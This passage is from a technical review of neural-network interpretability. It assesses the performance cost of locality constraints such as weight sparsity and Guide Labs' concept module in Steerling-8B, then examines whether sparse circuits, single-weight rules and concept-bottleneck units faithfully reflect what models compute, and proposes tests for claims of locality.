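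They do not say how much of the factor of 100 to 1,000 comes from hardware and how much from locality. With one weight in 1,000 nonzero, hardware built for dense matrices does about 1,000 multiplications for each useful one, which could account for most of the factor. But locality also reduces performance in a way that better hardware would not fix, since making a network of fixed dimensions sparser raised its loss.

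The same distinction applies to sparse activations. The TinyStories model of Korznikov and colleagues needed eight times as many units per layer as a dense model with the same loss, so hardware that doesn't exploit the sparsity would do eight times the feed-forward arithmetic. Hardware that skipped the inactive units' outgoing weights would do about four times as much as for the dense model. Schug's gating network, which avoids most of the remaining work, even lowered the loss for the same amount of arithmetic. With this kind of sparsity, the selection method and the hardware may affect the arithmetic needed to reach a given loss more than the limit on active units does.

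### Guide Labs' four families

Guide Labs made the most direct attempt to measure whether the loss in predictive performance grows with scale. In an earlier version of the work, Ismail and colleagues trained small, medium and large models with and without a concept module, using the same transformer and data for both models at each size. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly identical within each pair, and they called interpretability a "fixed tax". But benchmark averages are a coarse measure for small models, and matching the data doesn't account for the extra computation the concept module requires.

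The later study measured loss at matched compute. Guide Labs trained next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. For each of these four families, they chose four compute budgets, trained four to six model sizes at each budget, and fitted a curve to find the size with the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law to the lowest losses at the four budgets.

| Family | Exponent for loss | Fitted floor (nats) |
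|---|---|---|
| Next-token, ordinary | −0.060 | 1.857 |
| Next-token, with concepts | −0.070 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion, ordinary | −0.053 | 2.658 |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 | 1.942 |

Guide Labs concludes that adding a concept module reduces predictive performance by a small amount that stays fixed as scale increases. It compares models at equal numbers of operations, including the module's own, which is much fairer than comparing them at equal data. But the evidence that the penalty is small, and that it is fixed, is weaker than the summary suggests.

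#### Two shared budgets

The families with and without concepts shared only two compute budgets, 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. A third pair was close, at 10²⁰ and 1.1 × 10²⁰. The claim that the offset holds over three orders of magnitude therefore rests on direct comparisons across only one. The small runs range from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of them.

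Guide Labs shows the losses at the shared budgets in charts, without printed values, but the scales of the charts allow a rough estimate. The best ordinary next-token model reached about 2.6 nats with 10²⁰ operations, while the best one with concepts was still above 2.6 with three times as many. Following the fitted power laws back to the shared budgets gives these losses:

| Operations | Ordinary | With concepts | Approximate gap |
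|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.3 |

A gap of 0.3 nats is about 10% of the loss and corresponds to roughly five times the compute. By the same reasoning, the gap for the diffusion models is 0.3 to 0.4 nats. These estimates could easily be wrong by 0.1 nats, but even a gap of 0.2 nats, which looks small on a chart of losses, would correspond to about three times the compute, a substantial expense for a developer.

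#### The concept list in a small model

The estimated gap probably overstates the cost for large models, because every concept model in the study, however small, had to carry the full list of about 135,000 named and unnamed concepts. For each token, an ordinary transformer needs about

6*P* + 12*LdN*

operations, where *P* is the number of parameters, *L* here is the number of layers, *d* is the width of the residual stream and *N* is the length of the text in tokens. The concept module adds

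12*dn* + 6(2*dR* + *Rm*),

where *n* and *m* are the numbers of named and unnamed concepts, and *R* is 256, the size of a compressed representation that saves memory. The addition grows roughly in proportion to the width, while the transformer's own arithmetic grows much faster. Using the sizes that Guide Labs lists for its models, the formulas give:

| Transformer parameters | Parameters with the concept module | Extra operations per token |
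|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million | 82.8 million | 191% |
| 86.5 million | 190.5 million | 52% |
| 401 million | 540 million | 19% |
| 3.2 billion | 3.5 billion | 6% |

For Steerling-8B, the addition is about 3%. The addition shrinks with scale, and Guide Labs thinks this shrinkage makes the fitted exponents for concept models too steep. If we took the exponents literally, the ratio of concept models' next-token loss to that of models without concepts would fall by 2.3% with every tenfold increase in compute, and concept models would eventually predict text better.

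The added arithmetic probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The best model sizes at the shared budgets were probably in the low hundreds of millions of parameters, where the module adds perhaps 20 to 50% to the arithmetic, far less than a factor of five. The rest of the gap may come from the extra training losses, from switching off the remainder at random during training, or from settings that suit ordinary models better. Guide Labs used one peak learning rate for every size and family. Nobody has measured whether this remaining part of the gap shrinks, stays constant or grows with scale.

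#### An implausible floor

The fitted floors suggest a problem with the fits. The floor is the loss that remains with unlimited parameters and data, so it should depend on how unpredictable the text is, not on whether the model has a concept module. Yet adding concepts lowered the fitted floor by about 0.7 nats in both families. If that were accurate, a very large model with a concept module could predict text far better than any ordinary model could.

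More likely, the small concept models' losses start unusually high because of the oversized list and then fall quickly, which makes the fitted floor too low. The 90% intervals for the floor also overlap slightly, at 1.52 to 1.93 nats for ordinary next-token models and 0.49 to 1.59 for those with concepts, so it is just possible that both have the same floor. For the ordinary diffusion models, the estimated floor changed by about 1.5 nats depending on how the researchers measured the loss. Comparisons within each pair are more reliable because both models used the same measure, but the estimates are still too uncertain to rule out a penalty that grows with scale.

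Guide Labs offers Steerling-8B as a further test. A power law with a floor, fitted to the small diffusion models with concepts, predicted a loss of 2.61 nats at Steerling's budget, while one without a floor predicted 2.25. The actual loss was 2.72. The first prediction was much closer, but its error of 0.11 nats is 4% of the loss, which corresponds to about twice the compute under the conversion above. Steerling's data and masking schedule also differed from those of the small models. Because Guide Labs did not train a matching model without concepts, the forecast shows at most that the loss of concept models is predictable, not how the concepts affect the loss at 8 billion parameters.

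#### How to divide the budget

The loss in predictive performance also depends on which properties a developer wants the concepts to have. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and training data on the models with concepts. The models became better at detecting the labelled concepts and keeping the named and unnamed parts separate mainly with more parameters. The match between a concept's name and the tokens it promotes improved mainly with more training text.

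The split of compute between model size and training text that gives the lowest loss may therefore not give the best concepts. A developer who trained a larger model on less text to improve detection would accept a somewhat higher loss. The comparison of best losses leaves out this increase, and Guide Labs did not measure it.

### Steerling-8B against its peers

The only available comparison for the finished model is with models from other developers. Guide Labs tested Steerling-8B on seven benchmarks against six open models of similar size, which were trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. The last column leaves out the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH.

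| Model | Compute relative to Steerling | Average of all seven | Average without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6% | 61.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 48.2% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 49.3% | 64.3% |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 61.8% | 66.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 67.3% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 5 | 60.4% | 70.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16 | 60.0% | 71.1% |

Steerling scores about 6 percentage points below the six peers' average of 57.8%, or roughly 10% lower in relative terms. This is a respectable result for the compute, and it shows that a model with a large concept module can be useful, but the comparison does not isolate the module's effect.

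Steerling's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from mathematics, where the training data mattered greatly. After pretraining, Steerling answered 14% of the GSM8K problems correctly. In a trial, training on 10 billion more tokens, half of them mathematics, raised this to 44%. Steerling also had the advantage of newer, carefully filtered web text. LLaDA is probably the most similar model in the table, because it is also a diffusion model, and it scored 10 points higher with about twice the compute.

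Other differences put Steerling at a disadvantage. During pretraining, Guide Labs gradually hid more of each text, until about 80% of the tokens were typically hidden. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, peaked around the middle of the run and then fell by about a quarter. A later trial with a more even spread of masking rates recovered much of the loss. These effects of data and masking are large enough to hide or exaggerate the performance loss caused by the concepts.

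### The costs side by side

The table compares these results with those of the methods described earlier. Multipliers marked with an asterisk use the exponent of −0.060, and the others come more directly from the experiments.

| Method | Model size | What is local | Performance measure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse training | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Units and connections | Compute at comparable ability | 100 to 1,000 times |
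| SoLU with LayerNorm | Up to about 50 billion parameters | Strong activations of units | Loss | About 0.01 nats either way in most cases (1.06 times*) |
| Limit on the residual stream | 24 layers | Entries of the stream | Loss | 0.22 nats (5 times*) |
| Limit on feed-forward units | 5 layers | Units | Width at equal loss | 8 times the units |
| Competing modules | Small image classifier | Groups of units | Accuracy on 100 classes | 1.0 point |
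| Monet | 850 million to 4.1 billion parameters | Experts | Eight benchmarks | 0.6 to 1.7 points |
| Joint concept bottleneck | Image classifier | Named units in one layer | Wrong bird species | 19.9% instead of 17.5% |
| Guide Labs' concept module | Small next-token models | Concepts in the final layer | Loss at equal compute | Very roughly 0.3 nats (5 times*) |
| Selective gradient masking | 254 million parameters | One subject | Loss on general knowledge | 1.05 times |
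| GRAM | 200 million parameters | Four subjects | Loss on general text | 1.01 times |

The fairest comparisons pair a constrained model with an ordinary one of similar size or compute, trained on the same data. Selective gradient masking, GRAM, the competing modules and SoLU come closest, although the GRAM figure rests on a single run and some features in the SoLU model were probably hidden in small activations. Monet's comparison is nearly fair, but its models had somewhat more parameters than the baselines. The small Guide Labs models are well matched in compute, but the concept list is too large for them. Comparing Steerling-8B with its peers is a poor way to estimate how much concepts reduce performance, and the figure for weight-sparse training combines the effect of locality with that of unsuitable hardware.

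Even the table's fair comparisons cover methods with different goals. GRAM loses little predictive performance because it confines only four subjects, while weight-sparse training tries to make every part of the network readable. GRAM's result is good evidence that selected knowledge can be confined to its own part of a network with little loss in performance, but it doesn't show how much performance would drop if the whole network were local.

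The methods also show no common trend with scale. The theory of superposition predicts that networks without superposition will lose more performance as they grow, and SoLU without the LayerNorm did fall further behind at larger sizes. With the LayerNorm, the gap stayed near zero up to 50 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to data filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Monet's deficit grew with size only when the prompt included worked examples. The methods that most clearly avoid a growing performance loss leave most of the network free to use distributed codes.

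### An experiment that would settle it

Guide Labs' design needs only a few changes to measure the trend properly. Researchers would train ordinary and constrained models at the same four or more compute budgets, for example 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations. They would use identical data, find the best size and learning rate for each kind of model separately, and repeat the smaller runs with different random starting weights. They would also start with larger models or use a shorter concept list, to keep the list from dominating the result.

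They would then publish the losses and calculate the compute multiplier at each budget from the ordinary models' curve. If the multiplier stayed near 1.2, local models would need about 20% more compute than ordinary models to reach the same loss, whatever the budget. If it rose with the budget from 1.2 to 2 and then to 3, locality would become steadily less practical for larger models. For weight-sparse networks, they would report the number of operations with nonzero weights separately from the running time, to show how much improved hardware could help.

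Comparing Steerling-8B with an ordinary twin would add a useful check at a realistic size. Pretraining Steerling took about 21 days on 320 A100 processors, so a twin would be expensive, but a large laboratory could easily afford one. Researchers would also have to run the same locality tests on the constrained models at every size. Otherwise, the penalty could appear to stay constant only because the larger models had become less local.

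## Whether the locality obtained is real

A network can satisfy a constraint on its weights or units and still keep a distributed code where the constraint does not apply. This happened in SoLU networks, where normalization preserved features in small activations. A low compute multiplier may therefore mean only that the constraint was easy to get around. Small circuits, readable units and accurate concept scores are the usual evidence for locality, but each can appear in a network without it.

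### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest set of nodes that could do a task, which need not be the set the full model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated their work on simple English stories and tested the difference. Drori trained one dense two-layer model and three sparse ones, in which between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights were nonzero. There were three tasks:

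- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, as in "when mia was at the park, she"
- choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him"
- deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop

The main result mostly held up. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss, and the circuits looked readable. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was more modest. But Drori found four ways in which the circuits could misrepresent the model.

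In the most striking case, Drori changed the first pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a pattern no model would learn from stories. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the "correct" word a probability of about 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so the search does favour real behaviour to some extent. But because the search can also find a small circuit for something the model doesn't do, finding one is weak evidence of how the model does a task. Choosing among a vast number of possible subsets of nodes is itself a kind of training. Earlier researchers got good results on vision tasks just by selecting parts of networks with random weights.

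A circuit could also leave out an essential step. To choose between "he" and "she", one attention head in the full model attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had none of the queries or keys that produce this pattern, so the head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Anyone who studied the circuit alone would miss how the full model finds the name.

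Some nodes played different roles in the pruned circuit than in the full model. One was negative on female names in the circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the circuit.

Finally, circuits could behave differently from the model on new inputs. In the task with two names, every example used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. These rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 89% of mixed pairs and 81% of same-gender pairs, so it must mostly have been matching the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability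 on same-gender pairs, so they were using the second name instead. A researcher who pruned only once could have reached either conclusion about the model's rule, depending on the random start.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is at fault, and that the results are weak evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. Gao and colleagues' circuits may also be more faithful than Drori's. Gao and colleagues froze omitted nodes at their average values, while Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, although even the simple pronoun task would then need about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit also correctly predicted the full model's mistakes on new inputs, a test that many of Drori's circuits failed.

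#### Ablating against an adversary

The method can omit nodes that matter if their effects cancel out. Suppose two nodes add 3 and −3 to the score of the correct word. Ablating both leaves the score unchanged, so the search can leave both out, even though ablating either one alone would change the score by 3.

In a reply to Drori, a researcher working on parameter decomposition proposed ablating only some of the omitted nodes at a time. Ablating random subsets would expose many cancellations. A stricter version uses an adversary, a separate optimization that picks the subset with the highest loss. The adversary must use the same subset for a whole batch of examples, or it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual examples. The researcher suspected that circuits made of ordinary units had the same problem, but had not checked.

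The final normalization step also lets a circuit score well with only a few of the nodes that favour the correct word, because it scales their weak signal back up. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. Their behaviour on same-gender pairs improved in one model and got worse in another, so this change alone does not make circuits faithful.

Nobody seems to have used adversarial ablation to repeat the comparison of sparse and dense models. Until someone does, the sixteenfold difference in edges that Gao and colleagues reported applies only to the circuits their search finds, which may not be the ones the models use.

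Sparse weights don't always lead to small circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning an image transformer made its weights more modular but enlarged its circuits for recognizing classes. With 70% of the weights removed, these circuits included an extra 1.5 or 3.8 percentage points of the network's nodes, depending on the pruning criterion. As with the modules of Golechha and colleagues, modular weights did not produce modular computation. This does not contradict Gao and colleagues, whose models were sparse for much of their training and could adapt to sparsity as they trained.

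### Describing single weights

A circuit describes what a few parts do on one task, but the same parts may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe when a single weight matters across the whole training distribution. For each weight, they followed three steps:

1. They set the weight to zero and measured how much the model's prediction changed at every token.
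2. They gave a language model the places that accounted for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on each side. It wrote 100 candidate rules as short programs. One rule was "the token is 'import' or 'from'".
3. They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule held, and then only where it did not.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. Restoring the weight only where the rule holds leaves the loss 0.0001 too high, so it recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule does not hold leaves the loss 0.0008 too high, so it recovers 20%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8.

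A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of all tokens. Without the second condition, a rule that is always true would pass, because it would recover the whole effect. A random rule that holds at half of all tokens would score about 0.5, which is too low to pass.

The researchers then tested each weight's best rule on new text. In the strictest test, the rule's average score over ten new samples had to be reliably high.

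| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Reliable over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The dense story model is the fairest control because it has the same design and training text as the sparse one. The gap between them widened from less than twofold to more than sixfold as the test became stricter. The four models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the rules, although the percentages varied by up to about 30 points.

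This is better evidence of locality than a small circuit, since the rules had to work on text that wasn't used to choose them. But even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. Part of the gap between sparse and dense models may also come from measurement. In a dense network, a single weight usually affects the loss so little that noise can hide any pattern. Such small effects are expected in a distributed code, but they make "no reliable rule" a weaker finding for dense models than for sparse ones.

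The programs can express only simple rules, so some weights may have clear roles that the method cannot capture. In the quotation circuit, one weight makes the model less likely to close a string too early. Its best rule scored −0.98 when the program could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use up to eight previous tokens. A rule also describes only *when* a weight matters, not what it computes. Because the new text came from the same source as the original, the test does not show whether the rules would hold on unusual inputs such as jailbreaks.

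The weights show detail that the units' activations don't. One unit in the code model seems to detect numbers, but several of its nine incoming weights matter for numbers of different lengths, such as one, two or three digits. The label "numbers" would be correct for that unit but wouldn't explain how it works.

### How concept units leak

Concept units already have names, but they may carry more information than their names suggest. Most give a *soft* score between 0 and 1 instead of a *hard* yes or no, and the exact score can carry the extra information.

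Suppose a network must tell crows from ravens using one concept, "black wings". Both species have black wings, so the true answer is always yes, and if the species are equally common, the concept cannot distinguish them better than chance. But joint training might lead the network to score ravens 0.9 and crows 0.7. The final layer could then answer "raven" whenever the score exceeded 0.8, and be right every time. A test of concept accuracy would not detect this, because both scores round to yes.

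The problem appears when a user corrects the concept. Changing a crow's score from 0.7 to its true value of 1 makes the model classify the bird as a raven. Correct information can therefore make predictions worse, as it did in the jointly trained knee model of Koh and colleagues.

Leakage can occur without joint training. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a toy dataset in which the true concept is useless for predicting the label. A network trained only to detect the concept still produces soft scores that help predict the label, because they preserve some of the input's structure.

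#### Measuring leakage

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

*H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*),

where *y* is the label, *c* the hard concepts, *ĉ* the soft scores, and *H* the uncertainty that remains about the label. In the bird example, one bit of uncertainty remains given the hard concept and none given the score as well, so the leakage is one bit, or the whole answer.

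*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a more practical test. It takes the concepts least correlated with the label and trains two simple classifiers to predict the label, one from the concepts' true values and the other from the network's scores for them. If the scores predict the label better, they must contain information about it that the true values don't.

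Concepts can also leak information about one another, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes separate scores for this and for leakage about the label. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard bottleneck had a label-leakage score of 0.052, and two designs that represent each concept with many numbers instead of one scored 0.098 and 0.108. An "energy-based" design scored 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A very low leakage score can therefore mean that the concepts are irrelevant to the prediction.

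#### Hard concepts and side channels

The simplest remedy is to pass on only hard concepts, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat. In Park's *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), accuracy fell from 67.5% to 67.3% on bird species, from 69.6% to 68.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100.

Park got better results by modelling which concepts tend to occur together. Suppose people wear earrings 90% of the time when dressed up and 10% of the time otherwise, and the same is true of necklaces. If a photograph is equally likely to show someone dressed up or not, the model starts with a 50% probability of a necklace. When a user confirms the earrings, the probability that the person is dressed up rises to 90%, and the probability of a necklace rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Modelling these relationships gave accuracies of 72.4%, 71.5% and 40.0% on the three datasets,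 higher than with soft scores, and Park reports finding no leakage. At least some of the accuracy attributed to leakage can therefore come from legitimate relationships between concepts.

Hard concepts cannot supply information missing from the concept list. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works, concludes that when the list is incomplete, the missing information is either lost at the bottleneck or leaks through it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete lists are normal in practice, so some leakage is desirable as long as corrections still work.

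Espinosa Zarlenga reduced the bird task to 22 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a model with 500 extra unnamed units reached 73.3%. Normally, such a large side channel makes correcting the named concepts almost useless. Corrections worked well after the training loss was given an extra term that penalizes mistakes made when all the named concepts have their true values. On average, 4.3 of the five most influential units for each species were the same as in the model without a side channel, compared with 4.5 for two ordinary bottlenecks trained from different random starts.

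These results show that named concepts can still matter when a network has a side channel, but not that they explain its predictions. The unnamed units account for an improvement of about 26 percentage points, and 500 small influences can add up even if none is among the top five. Successful corrections are also limited evidence about what a unit normally detects. Espinosa Zarlenga applied the same training term to 22 units of a network that had no concept loss, and it also learned to respond to corrections, although those units matched their concepts only moderately well, with an average detection score of 0.81 (guessing gives 0.5).

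In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) train text classifiers with a side channel. They add concepts until the side channel's share of the prediction stops falling, then remove it. The final models had about 10 to 16 concepts. With the language model BERT, accuracy stayed within about a point of the ordinary classifier's on three datasets, but fell by 3.5 to 5.2 points on medical abstracts. Unnamed information can no longer reach the prediction through the side channel, but the concept scores are still soft and could leak it.

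### Guide Labs' contribution score

Steerling-8B keeps its side channel, so it matters how much of each prediction comes from the named concepts. Guide Labs reports a "concept contribution" of 0.876, which sounds as if named concepts account for nearly 88% of a prediction. The formula is

(|*N*| + |*U*|) / (|*N*| + |*U*| + |*R*|),

where *N*, *U* and *R* are the amounts that the named part, the unnamed part and the remainder add to a token's score. Guide Labs averages the result over many predictions.

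In the investing example, the named concepts added 1.8 + 2.8 = 4.6 to the score of "risk", the unnamed concept added 1.5, and the remainder added 0.9. The contribution counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it is 6.1/7.0, or 0.87. It would still be 0.87 if the named concepts had added nothing and the unnamed one had added 6.1. A high contribution therefore means that the model relies little on the remainder, but the model may still not rely much on concepts that people can read.

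In Guide Labs' own experiments on a smaller model, storing the unnamed vectors in full instead of in compressed form raised this score from about 0.80 to 0.90, but the named concepts matched their labels no better. Removing the remainder raises the score to exactly 1, whatever the named concepts do. During Steerling's pretraining, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.85, but in the last third of the run the information in the named and unnamed parts also began to overlap much more. The score can therefore rise even as separation worsens.

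The formula can also count changes that don't affect the model's predictions. If the unnamed part added 5 to every token's score, the contribution would usually rise, but no probability would change, because probabilities depend only on differences between scores. A better measure would be the rise in loss, in nats, when researchers ablate the named part, the unnamed part and the remainder in turn. None of Guide Labs' four standard measures of interpretability gives the named part's share by itself.

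The steering experiments also don't show how much the named concepts contribute when nobody intervenes. Guide Labs acknowledges that a concept can leak even when its contribution is exactly right. If a unit labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, the arithmetic correctly predicts the effect of changing the unit, but the label is incomplete.

### Tests for a claim of locality

These failures suggest four tests. The details depend on whether the claim is about a circuit or a named concept.

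| Test | For a circuit | For a named concept |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Keep the circuit and ablate random or adversarial subsets of everything else | Predict from the named concepts alone, using hard values |
| Necessity | Ablate only the circuit | Ablate the concept and look for copies elsewhere |
| New inputs | Use cases where rival explanations disagree | Use cases where the concept and the label do not go together as usual |
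| Controls | Search for a circuit for a nonsense task | Train with shuffled concept labels |

Tests of sufficiency and necessity can give different results. Korznikov and colleagues ran both on 16 prompts in their sparse TinyStories model, using circuits of 20 units. For 14 prompts, the circuit alone kept the probability of the right word to at least 95% of its value in the full model. Ablating the circuit reduced the probability to a fifth or less of that value for only 11 prompts. For some of the others, the word kept most of its probability, which suggests that the model had other paths to it, as Shone and Dunlap found for facts.

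The choice of control also matters. When Korznikov and colleagues ablated 11 random units instead of the 11 in one circuit, the probability of the right word barely changed. But only about one unit in a thousand is active on any given token in this model, so ablating most random units has no effect. Ablating 11 random active units would be a fairer comparison. Saha and colleagues used a stronger control for modular subspaces. They shuffled the content and style labels, which left the method just as free to fit a pattern even though none existed.

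When the purpose is safety, testing on new inputs deserves the most care. Drori's wrong circuits looked perfect until they were tested on inputs where both names had the same gender, and a transcoder's shortcut from Kyoto to "yen" would look right until someone changed the model's internal representation of the country. More text sampled at random from the same source may contain few such cases, so researchers have to construct them. To test a unit meant to detect requests for help with a weapon, they would need both harmless questions about weapons and dangerous requests that never mention one.
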